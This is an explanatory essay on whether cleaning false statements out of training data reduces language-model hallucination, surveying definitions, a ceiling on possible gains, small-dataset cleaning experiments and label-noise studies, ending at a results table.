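# Does removing errors from training data make language models confabulate less?

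## False statements in the data and false statements by the model

A language model writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models, and some of their answers are false. Researchers call a model's fluent, plausible but false statements hallucinations or confabulations. Models learn from text written by people, which contains plenty of mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to remove the mistakes before training. How much this can help depends on how many of the false answers repeat falsehoods in the training text, because others appear even when the text contained no such falsehood.

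### What a model learns from a false sentence

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In pretraining, the label at each position is the token that comes next in the document, whereas in other kinds of machine learning a person labels each example, for example by marking a photograph "cat" or "dog". Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a token that had probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one that had probability 0.01.

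When a web page repeats the myth that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, the training target after "may develop" is "arthritis", and training makes that word more probable in that context. The adjustment would be the same if the claim were true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text has no true/false labels, only examples of fluent language whose overall distribution the model has to approximate. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly says that the training objective is a plausible continuation, not a true one.

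A training example whose target is wrong is label noise. A false sentence on the web is label noise in a slightly odd sense, because the label is correct as a prediction of text and wrong only for someone who wants to use the model as a source of facts. This is part of why the noise is hard to remove. Nothing in the file marks the sentence as false, and the same words do no harm on a page that quotes them in order to refute them. Fiction raises a similar difficulty. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested several models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which fairly describes Isaac Asimov's stories but is false in the real world.

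### Copied errors and invented errors

A copied error is a false output that repeats a false statement in the training data. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a good example, because it is meaningless and a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to a scanning error that joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next in two papers from the 1950s. Decades later it appeared in some Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on public information about each model's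 data, they identified Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely source. They inferred this from comparing models, which is weaker evidence than finding the documents containing the error in the training data.

An invented error is a false output that no training statement asserts and that the model produced by generalizing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. It is much more likely that the model had learned what an answer to a birthday question looks like and filled in a date than that it repeated three different errors about one computer scientist, although nobody has ruled out that a web page gives one of those dates for him.

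The distinction goes back at least to Lin and colleagues, who used the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution. They contrasted this with an arithmetic error. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643), a mistake that need not have appeared on any web page. They expected larger models to make fewer arithmetic errors and more imitative ones, since a larger model fits its training text more closely, including the myths in it. Consistent with this, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful on their questions than one a sixtieth of its size. Those models date from 2021, and Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training have since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The mix of copied and invented errors therefore varies with the model. It also varies enormously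 with the questions, from mostly copied errors on a test full of popular myths to almost none on a test about the birthdays of obscure people.

### Which errors count as hallucinations

Counting hallucinations requires a reference for judging whether outputs are true or false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that researchers often leave this reference unstated, and ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced in such cases. The choice of reference can determine, before any experiment, whether cleaning training data counts as reducing hallucinations.

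*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, judges a model's output against its training data and the user's input. An output that any part of the training data supports is not a hallucination, even if it is false. In one example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That answer is wrong by late 2024, after the Paris games, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A model does hallucinate if it describes the unique collections of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data do not support.

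Under this definition, an error copied from the training data is not a hallucination, so removing falsehoods from the data cannot lower the hallucination count by preventing copied errors. Bang and colleagues have sensible reasons for this definition. Checking an output against the data requires no outside authority on what is true. The two kinds of error also need different remedies, since a model can avoid fabricating by declining to answer, but declining does not update its knowledge of the Olympics.

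Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods whatever their origin, so they include both kinds of error. They point out that the two definitions agree when the training data contain only truths, because the data then support no factual errors. The definitions differ on errors the model repeats from its training data, which are the ones cleaning is supposed to remove. Anyone who wants to know whether people will get fewer false answers has to judge the answers by whether they are true.

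The word "confabulation" also has narrower uses, which conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because of common misconceptions in its data. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that no rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting corrects. A thoroughly learned myth could therefore be a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'. The reverse is true of an answer that is right on some tries and wrong on others. The broad sense of the word covers both kinds of error, so it suits a question about how bad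 data affect a model.

### The most that cleaning can remove

Suppose a model gives false answers to a share h of questions, and a share b of those false answers are errors copied from the training data. Perfect cleaning, which replaces every falsehood in the data with the truth and changes nothing else, can lower the error rate by at most h × b, leaving a rate of at least h × (1 − b).

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, so h is 20%. Of the 200 false answers, 60 repeat something false in the training data, so b is 30%. Removing errors from the data could then lower the error rate by at most 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, from 20% to 14%. If b were 5%, the same work would lower it by at most one percentage point.

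The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. For example, cleaning the data may change how often the model abstains, meaning that it answers "I don't know" instead of guessing. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The models differ by 49 points in h, although they gave almost the same share of correct answers. Anyone comparing a model before and after cleaning therefore has to check that the cleaning did not merely change how often the model guesses.

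The ceiling, h × b, can also be too low. Bang and colleagues observe that contradictory training data can lead to an output that matches no specific part of the data. Judged by its content, such an output is an invented error, but bad data helped cause it, so cleaning might remove it too. The same would be true if a model learned a false rule from many false examples and applied it to a new case. So h × b limits only the direct gain, which comes from falsehoods the model no longer repeats. Any further gain has to come from a change in how the model generalizes.

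In practice the more common trouble is that cleaning falls short of the ceiling, because most cleaning deletes and does not correct. To delete a false sentence one only has to detect it. To correct it one needs the right answer. Where the truth also stands elsewhere in the data, deletion may do nearly as well: without the pages that assert the knuckle myth, the pages that refute it remain. Now imagine an obituary that misprints someone's date of birth, with no other source for the date. After deletion the model has no date at all. When the data lack the relevant information, Bang and colleagues write, a model may fabricate a response, and a guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right. The copied error has become an invented one. (Kalai and colleagues prove that errors of this sort arise even from training data without a single falsehood.)

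In the invented example, suppose that for 20 of the 60 copied errors the correct fact appears elsewhere in the data, and the model now answers correctly. Of the other 40, it abstains on 10 and guesses wrongly on 30. The table shows the result under both definitions.

| Training data (invented numbers) | False answers per 1,000 questions | Hallucinations as HalluLens defines them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 140 |
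| Falsehoods corrected | 140 | 140 |
| Falsehoods deleted | 170 | 170 |

Deleting false statements from the training data achieves half of what correcting them does. Under the HalluLens definition, deletion makes confabulation worse, because the data no longer supports 30 errors that it used to support.

Deletion also removes true text. Snoswell and colleagues remark that a keyword filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would discard their own article about the mistake. Ordinary filtering can also remove a lot of useful text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a language model, reports what happened to useful factual documents that appeared in a search's top five results. Only 35% were in the final training set, while 24% had been collected but filtered out and 41% had never been collected. The filters had therefore removed about two in five of the useful documents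 collected. Each discarded page may have held the only statement of some fact, and a model without that fact may guess.

### What the usual methods select on

Most cleaning of large training sets uses three methods. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text, usually by matching runs of words (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*). Data pruning drops examples based on a score, often perplexity, which depends on the likelihood a model assigns to the text (*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, 2025). Quality filtering keeps the documents that a rule or a classifier rates as good. The classifier examined in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ranks documents by their resemblance to a small high-quality set.

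None of the three determines whether a statement is true, so a well-written falsehood that appears once can pass them all. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The documents' average score from a widely used filter for educational value rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5. If the model followed its instructions, the documents were no more accurate than before.

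A few recent projects are exceptions and do look at correctness. Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026), in *Edu-QuRating*, trained a scorer on a language model's judgments, with factual accuracy as one of six criteria, and used such scores to filter pretraining text. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a mathematics model, used a language model to look for clear logical or mathematical errors in documents sampled from each source. However, a language model used as a judge can share the misconceptions it is meant to catch. Garrod and colleagues also report their filter's effect as accuracy on nine benchmarks, which is different from the rate of false statements.

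The belief that curated data reduce hallucination is nonetheless common. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that data management in both pretraining and fine-tuning "can be a promising solution to hallucination". They cite research that traces hallucination to two causes, a lack of pertinent knowledge and the absorption of false knowledge from the training text. Removing text can only help with the second. The pretraining curation they cite, in models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, mainly extracts high-quality data, so it reduces false knowledge only to the extent that well-written text is also more accurate. *PretrainRL* (2026) argues instead that the deeper reason for factual hallucination "lies not in noisy or polluted data" but in pretraining itself, which fits a model to a corpus where facts are very unevenly represented. In terms of the ceiling, the two papers disagree about the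 size of b.

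## Cleaning small datasets for restaurant descriptions, dialogue and news summaries

The clearest successes of data cleaning date from 2019 to 2022, when researchers still trained a separate, fairly small model for each writing task, such as turning a restaurant's listing into a sentence, answering questions from an encyclopedia passage, or summarizing news articles. Each training example pairs an input with a text that a person wrote from it, so anyone can check the text against the input. Researchers in this field call a statement hallucinated if the input does not support it, even if it is true, so the hallucination rates they report include some true statements.

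### Restaurant descriptions that leave facts out

The E2E dataset contains short restaurant descriptions by crowdworkers, each with the list of facts that the worker had to express. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, give the example of Cotto, a coffee shop whose list has seven entries, or slots: name, type, food, price range, customer rating, area and a nearby landmark. One worker left out the price and moved Cotto from the riverside to the city centre. The slot error rate counts such mistakes:

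slot error rate = (added facts + missing facts + wrong values) / number of slots

That description scores 2/7, or 29%. The rate over the whole training set was 17.69%.

Rewriting tens of thousands of descriptions would have taken a lot of labor, so Dušek and colleagues kept the descriptions and changed the lists to match, using a script that finds mentions of each slot by pattern matching. For Cotto, the script deleted the price from the list and changed the area to the city centre. The list only had to agree with the text, not with Cotto's real location, so the script could correct errors without any outside source of truth. A manual check of 200 cleaned examples still found at least one mistake in 39 of them, and a slot error rate of 4.2%.

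They then trained TGen, a small neural text generator, on both versions. Its slot error rate fell from 15.94% to 0.97%, a reduction of 94%. TGen can also use a reranker, which picks the candidate sentence that best matches the list, and with the reranker the rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, or by 97%. They also tried correcting only one kind of error at a time. Without the reranker, the results on the original test set were:

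| Training data | Facts omitted | Facts added | Wrong values | Slot error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.77% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| Only added facts corrected | 13.08% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 13.09% |
| Only omissions corrected | 2.26% | 0.14% | 0.22% | 2.61% |
| Everything corrected | 0.56% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.97% |

Nearly all of TGen's errors, and nearly all the errors that cleaning removed, were omissions, which are not false statements. Added facts and wrong values together rose from 0.17% to 0.41%, although numbers this small don't mean much. When Dušek and colleagues read 100 outputs from the version with the reranker, trained on the original data, they found 22 omissions and no added facts or wrong values. The 97% figure is therefore very weak evidence about confabulation.

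It is much better evidence for the more general claim that a model learns the ways its examples depart from their inputs. There is also some weak evidence that the model learns each kind of error separately. On a test set with corrected lists, and with the reranker, correcting only the added facts in the training data cut additions from 0.40% to 0.05%, while correcting only the omissions left additions at 0.37%.

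Cleaning also raised the number of distinct lists from 4,862 to 8,362, and the added variety might have helped by itself. Dušek and colleagues think the improvement came from accuracy, but they planned further experiments to separate the two effects. The error rate of a second generator, SC-LSTM, fell only slightly, from 31.51% to 29.37%. Before cleaning, its error rate was already far higher than that of its training data, so most of its mistakes probably came from the model.

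### Dialogue models that exceed the error rate of their data

People writing dialogue add information that their source doesn't support, a problem that E2E mostly lacks. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations between crowdworkers, one person asks about a topic and the other, the "wizard", answers using a Wikipedia snippet. One wizard, given a snippet defining surfing, replied that they loved to surf. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists judge 200 responses from this dataset and from two similar ones, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. More than 60% of the responses in each contained something that the snippet did not support. Over half of these hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are normal in conversation between people but make no sense from a program that has not had the experiences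 it describes.

The same linguists then judged 200 responses from each of three models fine-tuned on each dataset. The models were GPT-2, a general language model; DoHA, which has a separate mechanism for reading the snippet; and CTRL, which is GPT-2 with added markers that steer it towards objective, supported statements.

| Dataset | Human responses in the data | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
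| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-2 added errors of its own, hallucinating 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people it learned from. Its hallucinations were also more severe on Wizard of Wikipedia, where responses with no supported content rose from 19.7% in the human data to 66.0% in GPT-2's output. DoHA's gaps of six points on the first two datasets could be chance, since there were only 200 responses per model on each dataset. CTRL did not noticeably amplify hallucination on any dataset, but its low rate on Wizard of Wikipedia came with a drawback. There, 42% of its responses were supported yet uncooperative, mostly because it copied chunks of the snippet without regard to the conversation.

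Dziri and colleagues offer several guesses, which they did not test, about why a model might produce unsupported statements more often than they appear in its training data. In training, a model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, so one error can lead to another. Training also pushes the model to give some probability to every example, including the bad ones. Sampling words at random may produce an unsupported answer even when the supported one is the most probable. Patterns learned in pretraining on internet text may also contribute.

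### Rewriting the responses

Many of the same researchers then created *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) by having crowdworkers edit 84.7% of the wizard's responses in a large part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The crowdworkers replaced unsupported statements with facts from the snippet, or had the wizard say so when the snippet held no answer. In the surfing example, the wizard no longer claims to be an enthusiast and instead explains that it is a bot and cannot surf. The share of supported responses rose from 20.9% to 94.4%.

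According to human judges, T5, another language model of the period, hallucinated in 55.8% of its responses after fine-tuning on the original data and in 23.2% after fine-tuning on the edited data, which had about a third as many examples. Unlike the E2E result, this large fall concerns statements that the model made up. But only 5.6% of the edited training responses contained a hallucination, so the model's rate was now about four times that of its data.

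The models differed oddly in how much they amplified errors in their training data. The error rate rose from 62% in the training data to 81% in the output for GPT-2, and from about 6% to 23% for T5, while TGen's output was slightly cleaner than its training data. If sampling simply favored whatever most examples do, T5's output should have been cleaner than the edited data it was trained on. It seems safer to assume that models have their own sources of error, which are easier to see once the data's errors are gone.

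An automatic classifier gave a much more favorable result for the same comparison, with the hallucination rate falling from 46.5% to 4.3%. Dziri and colleagues had trained the classifier on labels from this project, but people found about five times as many hallucinations as it did in the output of the model trained on cleaned data.

Several of their other comparisons bear on how cleaning works:

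- Loss truncation, a method that ignores training examples on which the model has a high loss, brought T5 down to 42.5% on the unedited data. Automatic dropping thus achieved well under half of what rewriting did.
- Fine-tuning first on the original data and then on the edited data gave 20.9%. The bad examples did no visible harm when the good ones came last.
- T5 fine-tuned on the edited conversations hallucinated in 41.0% of its responses on TopicalChat, against 71.4% for a T5 fine-tuned on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, which is about films, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%.

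Nobody had corrected any statement in TopicalChat or CMU-DoG, so what carried over must be the habit of staying with the snippet. The experiment also did more than remove errors, because it added thousands of examples of good behavior, including admissions of ignorance. The best model trained on the edited data responded properly to 83.2% of unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data, though the two also differed in training method. It is unclear how much of the fall in confabulation came from removing bad examples and how much from supplying good ones.

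### Tracing invented names from twenty corrections

Rewriting 21,000 responses is expensive. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) tested whether a handful of corrected outputs could be used to locate the bad training examples instead. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a language model often used for summarizing, on New York Times articles and their summaries. In 18.05% of its summaries, the fine-tuned model named a person the article did not mention.

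Their method starts from 20 such summaries, which they edited by hand to remove the invented name. They took two copies of the model and trained one for a few steps on the corrected summaries and the other on the faulty ones. Every example in the training set then gets a score:

score = loss under the corrected copy − loss under the faulty copy

An example scores high if the model assigns it a lower probability after learning not to invent names, which suggests that the example had encouraged the model to invent them. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, used it to rank the whole training set, deleted the highest-ranked examples and trained BART again.

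The comparison between the two copies matters a great deal, because most ways of making a good summary more likely leave the bad one just as likely as before. In a trial where London was changed to Belfast in some training summaries, the method without its final classifier scored 86 out of 100 at ranking the altered examples first. With the comparison removed as well, it scored 18.

Deleting 20,000 examples lowered the rate of invented names from 18.05% to 11.90%, a fall of 34%. The best older method, which looks for training examples similar to the faulty output, achieved a fall of 17%. Deleting 50,000 lowered the rate to 5.24%, but the summaries matched the human ones slightly less closely. For comparison, deleting every training summary in which name-recognition software found an unsupported person, about 23,000 summaries, left a rate of 7.14%. The software missed some names, so part of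 that remaining 7.14% still came from the data. Ladhak and colleagues' method also worked on the E2E data, where five corrected outputs were enough to cut semantic errors from 6.08% to 2.76%.

Times summaries often begin with the name of the critic or columnist, as in "Peter Marks reviews David Marshall Grant play Snakebit", but the article text given to the model lacks the byline. These were the bad examples, even though the summaries are presumably right about who wrote the reviews. From many of them, BART learned to open a summary of a review with a critic's name, and it made one up when the name was missing from the text. It credited the Snakebit review to Ben Brantley. After cleaning, it wrote "Review of David Marshall Grant's new play" and named no critic.

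So true statements in the training data caused false statements in the output. The model could have made this error even if no training summary contained the claim that Brantley reviewed Snakebit. That makes it an invented error, yet deleting data removed it. A ceiling based only on copied errors would not include this gain. Cleaning also removed correct information. The uncleaned model had correctly named George Vecsey as the author of a column on the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr., but the cleaned model omitted his name, which the automatic measure counts as one fewer hallucination.

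Methods for finding influential examples have since had mixed results. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on larger language models and found that none was best on every task and that simple baselines sometimes did as well.

### Repetitions with newer models

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest repetition, using medical data. Two medical experts found 286 unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. As with the bylines, most were probably not mistakes, because doctors know things that the notes in the dataset leave out. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary after fine-tuning on the original 100 summaries and 1.55 after fine-tuning on cleaned versions, with no more key facts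 missing. GPT-4, which was not fine-tuned, produced 0.70 with five original examples in its prompt, 0.40 with five cleaned examples and 0.45 with none. For GPT-4, then, cleaning mostly removed the harm that the original examples had done. The test covered only 20 patients, so the GPT-4 differences are very uncertain.

On the same task, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 29 hallucinations when prompted without fine-tuning and 57 after fine-tuning on clinicians' uncleaned summaries. Unsupported medical procedures rose from 2 to 11. GPT-5, also prompted without fine-tuning, produced 36 hallucinations. The researchers did not fine-tune on cleaned versions of the clinicians' summaries, so the experiment measures the effect of training on noisy summaries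 but not how much cleaning them would help.

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 to answer questions from a television manual, and cleaning the training answers helped little. The manual supported 88.0% of the model's claims after training on uncleaned answers, 88.1% after training on answers cleaned by a person and 89.7% on answers cleaned by GPT-4o. Without any fine-tuning, it supported 90.8%. Llama 3 had written the training answers itself and was already mostly right, so there was little to clean, and the dataset had only 534 examples. When a larger Llama 3 did the cleaning, the share fell to 82.0%, which suggests that a poor cleaner can do harm.

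Models that write restaurant descriptions, dialogue or news summaries have the source in front of them, whereas *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested models that had to write biographies from memory. Each model was fine-tuned on biographies it had written itself, with some claims removed. Mistral 7B got 53.4% of its claims right when the removed claims were chosen at random, and 69.5% when they were the ones Wikipedia didn't support. The two versions declined to answer about equally often, so this is fairly clear evidence that removing errors helped. Yet training on Wikipedia's own text gave only 54.9%, probably in part because fine-tuning a model on true facts it doesn't know can encourage it to guess. Keeping the claims that the model's internal states marked as true gave the best result, 76.6%, although more of those claims were false by Wikipedia's standard.

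In a newer form of amplification, the faulty training text comes from the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes the whole text more likely if the answer is correct. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements from reasoning that led to correct answers, turned each into a multiple-choice question and tracked how often the model chose the falsehood later in training. Across six open models, the rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that had received no reward. It rose just as much for statements the model had retracted a moment later. A multiple-choice test does not show that the model will produce these falsehoods unprompted, but cleaning human-written data could not prevent the model from learning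 them.

### Why the method fits a web corpus poorly

Errors were common in the datasets where cleaning first succeeded. About 18% of the slots in E2E were wrong, and most dialogue responses contained something unsupported. Encyclopedic text is much cleaner. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, give or take 1.7 points. The actual error rate could be lower, because one side of a contradiction may be true, or higher, because a myth that every article repeats contradicts nothing. The rest of the web presumably has more errors than Wikipedia, but it would need far more to be as noisy as the dialogue data.

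Checking the text for errors is the bigger obstacle. A script could repair E2E because each restaurant description came with a list of facts. Web pages have no such list. Finding an inconsistency in Wikipedia means comparing articles with one another, which doesn't show which article is right. Some large datasets do have something to check the text against. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) used image-recognition tools to test whether the objects in a machine-written caption appear in the picture. Models trained on the best-scoring captions, a set 2.5 to 5 times smaller than the original, described images more accurately and in no less detail.

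The small datasets also differ from web text in what their errors teach a model. Thousands of reviews that open with a critic's name teach it one habit, so deleting some of them improves its summaries of articles it has never seen. A false sentence about knuckle-cracking mainly teaches it a claim about knuckles, and deleting that sentence should do little for its answers about birthdays. Web text may well teach a model to answer confidently, because people seldom publish a page to say they don't know something. But the model would learn that habit from true pages as much as from false ones, so removing the falsehoods would leave it in place. The small datasets look much more like fine-tuning data, which pairs requests with responses and can set how a model answers with a few thousand examples.

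## Training on right and wrong answers to the same problem

A web corpus often contains both the right and the wrong answer to a question, as with the myth about cracking knuckles. If a model already learns the right answer despite the false pages, deleting them helps little. Researchers first studied when this happens using image classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers, so the labels for and against each one are easy to count.

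### How correct labels outvote random ones

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network still learned to reproduce every label in its training set. It classified 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% when the same network was trained on the true labels. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the error rate on new photographs rose steadily with the share randomized. Networks can therefore memorize individual wrong answers, and doing so makes them worse at other examples.

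A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, got what looks like the opposite result. For each correctly labeled image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 images with random labels. Their best network still recognized 91% of new digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference comes from the design. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added wrong ones, whereas in the earlier experiment each wrong label replaced a correct one. They found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. The network still needed enough correct examples. To reach 90% on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

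A small example shows why so much noise can be tolerable. Suppose an image of a 7 appears ten times in the training data, once with the correct label and nine times with a label drawn at random from the ten digits. On average, 0.9 of the nine random labels will also be a 7. So the digit 7 gets 1.9 of the ten labels, and every other digit gets 0.9. In general, with α random labels for each correct one and m possible answers:

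share of the right answer = 1/(1 + α) + α/(m(1 + α))

share of each wrong answer = α/(m(1 + α))

With α = 9 and m = 10, these shares are 0.19 and 0.09. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match them. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then output 7 and be right every time. A model that samples, drawing an answer at random according to its probabilities, would be wrong 81% of the time. Removing the nine random labels would eliminate all of the second model's errors but would not improve the first model's accuracy. Language models usually sample, often with settings that favor the more probable tokens, so they fall between these two cases.

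Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this. With enough data, certain neural networks become as accurate as the best possible classifier if the wrong labels are spread evenly over all the wrong classes and their share is below (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten. Evenly spread noise moves all the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the right answer remains the most probable. The limit falls to 50% if the wrong labels for a class all go to the same other class, for example if every mislabeled 7 becomes an 8. In the example above, the top answer was right even though 81% of the labels were wrong, but it would have been 8 if all of those wrong labels had been 8s. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that uneven noise did little extra harm until the most common wrong label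 was nearly as common as the right one.

All of this depends on having many examples that bear on the same answer. Handwritten 7s look alike, so thousands of correctly labeled ones can outweigh a mislabeled one. Birthdays share no such pattern, so if a person's date of birth appears only once in the corpus and is misprinted, the rest of the corpus can't correct it, however clean it is. Such an error may at least have little effect on other answers. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which had perfectly memorized the same random labels still differed substantially on new images, so such labels determine fairly little beyond the examples that carry them.

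### Errors that agree with one another

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, which makes it harder for correct labels to outweigh them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested the effect of correcting real labels. Word sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. Standard systems for it had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. The researchers used a recent language model to relabel the main training corpus, then retrained three of these systems and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled, so errors in the original labels had been lowering the systems' accuracy. The annotators may have made the same mistakes repeatedly, or many word senses may have had too few examples for the correct labels to outweigh the wrong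 ones.

Popular misconceptions are a natural source of consistent error in web text, because people who repeat one all give the same wrong answer. A falsehood planted in many documents, as in experiments with medical misinformation, is also a consistent error. Lin and colleagues found that the best model of 2021 answered 58% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. They asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest answered that you smash a mirror, the second largest that it will shatter into a million pieces, and the largest that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that did not involve misconceptions, so they were not worse at answering questions in general.

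These figures overstate how often models of that period repeated myths, since Lin and colleagues chose over half of the questions partly because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. The test also cannot show whether the models repeated whichever claim was more common in their training text, because that would require counting how often the text asserts and denies each myth.

### A corpus in which half the solutions are wrong

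Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled these frequencies exactly. The main corpus has 5,000 mathematics problems, in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors are random. For instance, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11, when the right answer is 2x + 15. In the other version, all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on each version and measured how much probability they gave to the correct solution:

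correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P over every wrong solution the error generator could produce)

A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score exactly 50%.

Previous research on contradictory data had mostly compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be very misleading. Each problem had on average 12 possible random errors, and the corpus contained one of them. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to the correct solution and, because it hasn't memorized which error the corpus contained, spreads the rest evenly over the 12. Each wrong solution then gets about 4%, so the correct one easily wins every pairwise comparison, even though half of the model's sampled answers would be wrong.

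| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent errors | Pairs won against the one random error in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, 9 points more than its frequency, whereas the pairwise comparison suggests an advantage of 37 points. In a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a right or a wrong solution, the share at that size was 59.4%, and the advantage was already present at 12 million parameters. The preference for the correct solution therefore seems real but modest. A model that sampled from these solutions would still be wrong about four times in ten.

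The models showed no preference for correct solutions over those that followed consistent false rules, at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

### Training on correct solutions only

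Krestnikov tested whether the smallest model's share of 18.6% meant that it preferred wrong solutions to right ones, using a related corpus of arithmetic problems that contained no false rule. This control is the closest the paper comes to a data-cleaning experiment. In another version of the corpus, half the solutions were wrong because they added an amount from a 64-entry table to the first product. The table below gives the correct share for both versions, again counting every wrong solution that such a 64-entry table could produce.

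| Parameters | Half the solutions wrong | No false solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 22.3% | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 36.2% | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 43.9% | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 51.3% | 99.7% |

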